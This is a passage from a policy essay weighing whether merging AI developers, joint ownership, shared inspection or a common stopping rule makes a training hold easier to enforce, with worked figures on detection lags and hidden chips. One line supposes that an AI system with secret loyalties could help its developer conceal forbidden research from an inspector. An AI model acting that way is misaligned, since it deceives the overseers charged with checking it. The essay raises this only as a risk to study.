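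A merged developer would have more employees, any of whom could report a breach. Racing also encourages secrecy, so rivals may know less about each other than assumed in these numbers. But employees risk their careers by reporting a breach, whereas a rival benefits from doing so. An employee of the country's only developer would also have nowhere else in the country to do the same work. A merger therefore makes whistleblower protection more important.

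Forethought is especially concerned about secret loyalties, hidden tendencies in an AI system to serve a small group of people. With only one developer, fewer independent experts could find them. Under a hold, an AI system with such loyalties might help its developer conceal forbidden research from the inspector.

A regulator can also punish a developer more easily if another developer can replace it. In February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because it had refused to give the Pentagon unlimited use of its technology. *A Roadmap for AI, If Anyone Will Listen* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours later. As this case shows, a government can also use its leverage against developers that restrict their AI. A government that depended on one supplier would find it harder to punish that supplier, whether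 for being too cautious or for not being cautious enough.

A regulator could partly solve this problem by stopping a developer's research while letting it keep serving customers with existing models, so even a sole supplier could face a serious penalty. That wouldn't help if the government owned the project, because it would then be investigating itself. Forethought asks what would make such a project respect its checks and balances once it had enormous power. A monopoly has no rivals to lose customers to, so the limits on it depend on policy, which the government can change.

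### What joint ownership, shared inspection and common rules can do instead

Developers can reduce many of the costs of numbers without a full merger.

| Arrangement | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Full merger | Separate decisions and commercial rivalry among the merged developers | Data centres and teams to inspect, and rivalry with outsiders |
| Joint ownership | The shared owner's profit when one company takes another's customers | Separate managers, who may still want to win |
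| Shared inspection | The need for every developer to check every other | Rivalry, and developers that refuse to stop |
| Common stopping rule | Separate decisions about when to stop, and the pressure to keep up if everyone complies | The need for checks, and the profit from a secret breach |

Joint ownership has some political support. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in shares to a public fund, according to Fortune (2026). The public would get voting rights and board seats. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that Trump administration officials had also discussed buying stakes in several AI companies, and that Altman had suggested OpenAI might give up shares voluntarily.

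A fund with equal stakes in all three companies would gain nothing if one took customers from another, but would lose from a disaster at any of them, so it would have good reason to vote for a hold. But the managers and other shareholders of each company could still profit from a breach, so the fund would need enough votes to overrule them. The fund might also prefer high dividends to safety.

METR's work with four companies shows that one organisation can inspect rival developers without a merger, but also that it may struggle to discuss what it finds. According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, for months only a tiny group at METR could see and discuss all the information behind its joint report. When a wider range of experts could comment, they raised many points that the group hadn't considered.

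A stopping rule that binds every developer deals with rivalry most directly. In Gan's model, going from three racing developers to two cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 53%, not counting the effect of the extra computing power a merged developer would have. Even a modest shared rule, which delayed all three developers by no more than 12 months, would cut the risk to 47%, but only if somebody enforced it.

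The critic in the online discussion argued that rules strict enough to decide who may train which models already amount to centralisation. Forethought's paper uses that word only when a single project does all the pretraining. This matters for enforcement because companies under a strict regulator are still separate organisations that can expose each other and replace one that loses its licence. The paper suggests requiring anyone who wants to train a significantly more capable AI to get a central body's approval first. It also acknowledges that good regulation is hard, and that without a merger, governments may fail to reduce racing at all.

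Many people in the industry seem to prefer restraint on all developers. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that AI executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose it. Plan A would go further and increase the number of developers. One of its creators wrote in *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* that it would put frontier AI in the hands of more companies in more countries, to limit the concentration of power. The plan can allow this because two governments would jointly control the chips all those developers use.

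### Merging five developers into two, or only the three smallest

In the Forethought discussion, someone who defended having several projects thought two were probably better than either one or six. Whether a merger makes a hold easier to enforce depends on which developers it combines.

Suppose five developers each have 20% of the market and 20% of the group's computing power. A training run that passes the held capability level needs 15% of that computing power, so any of the five could break the hold. If two of them merge and the other three also merge, one of the resulting developers has 40% and the other has 60%.

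Now suppose the five developers start out unequal. Two leaders have 35% each and three smaller developers have 10% each, so only the leaders could break the hold. The three smaller developers then merge, while the leaders stay separate.

The table gives every developer, merged or not, a 5% chance of being unwilling to hold. The tolerable lag comes from the cartel condition with a monthly discount factor of 0.98 and depends on the smallest developer able to break the hold.

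| | Five equal developers | Merged into two | Two leaders and three small developers | Three smallest merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 20% each | 60%, 40% | 35%, 35%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 35%, 35%, 30% |
| Developers able to break the hold | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Chance that at least one of them is unwilling | 23% | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Longest tolerable detection lag | 11 months | 25 months | 21 months | 18 months |

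Merging the five equal developers helps by every measure in the table. Merging the three smallest of five unequal developers makes the hold harder to enforce. It cuts the number of companies from five to three, but enforcement depends on how many developers could break the hold, and that number rises from two to three.

Merging the smallest developers weakens a short hold but can strengthen a long one. If the computing power needed for the forbidden run halves every year, each of the three small developers could do the run alone after about seven months. Without a merger, five developers could then break the hold, and they would have to notice a breach within five months. With the merger, still only three could break it, and they would have 18 months to notice.

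*Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) urges countries other than the United States and China to pool their money, data and researchers to compete at the frontier. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in those countries. If the project succeeded, several countries that can't break a hold today would together form a developer that could.

Merging the five equal developers into two also makes a secret breach easier. Suppose inspectors fail to find 5% of each developer's chips. Each of the original five would secretly have 1% of the group's computing power, while the larger merged developer would have 3%. At the same rate of improvement, the first entirely hidden breach would become possible after about 2.3 years instead of 3.9. The merged developer would also have only one rival that could notice the breach.

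In the unequal case, the leaders could absorb the three small developers instead, one taking two and the other taking one. That would leave two developers with 55% and 45%, and a tolerable lag of about 30 months, without creating a new developer able to break the hold. But it would reward the companies that had moved fastest, perhaps by taking the least care. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* warns against policies that disadvantage cautious laboratories or that someone could misuse to concentrate power in a few companies. If one of the small developers had fallen behind because it was careful, the merger would give its chips and staff to a less careful competitor.
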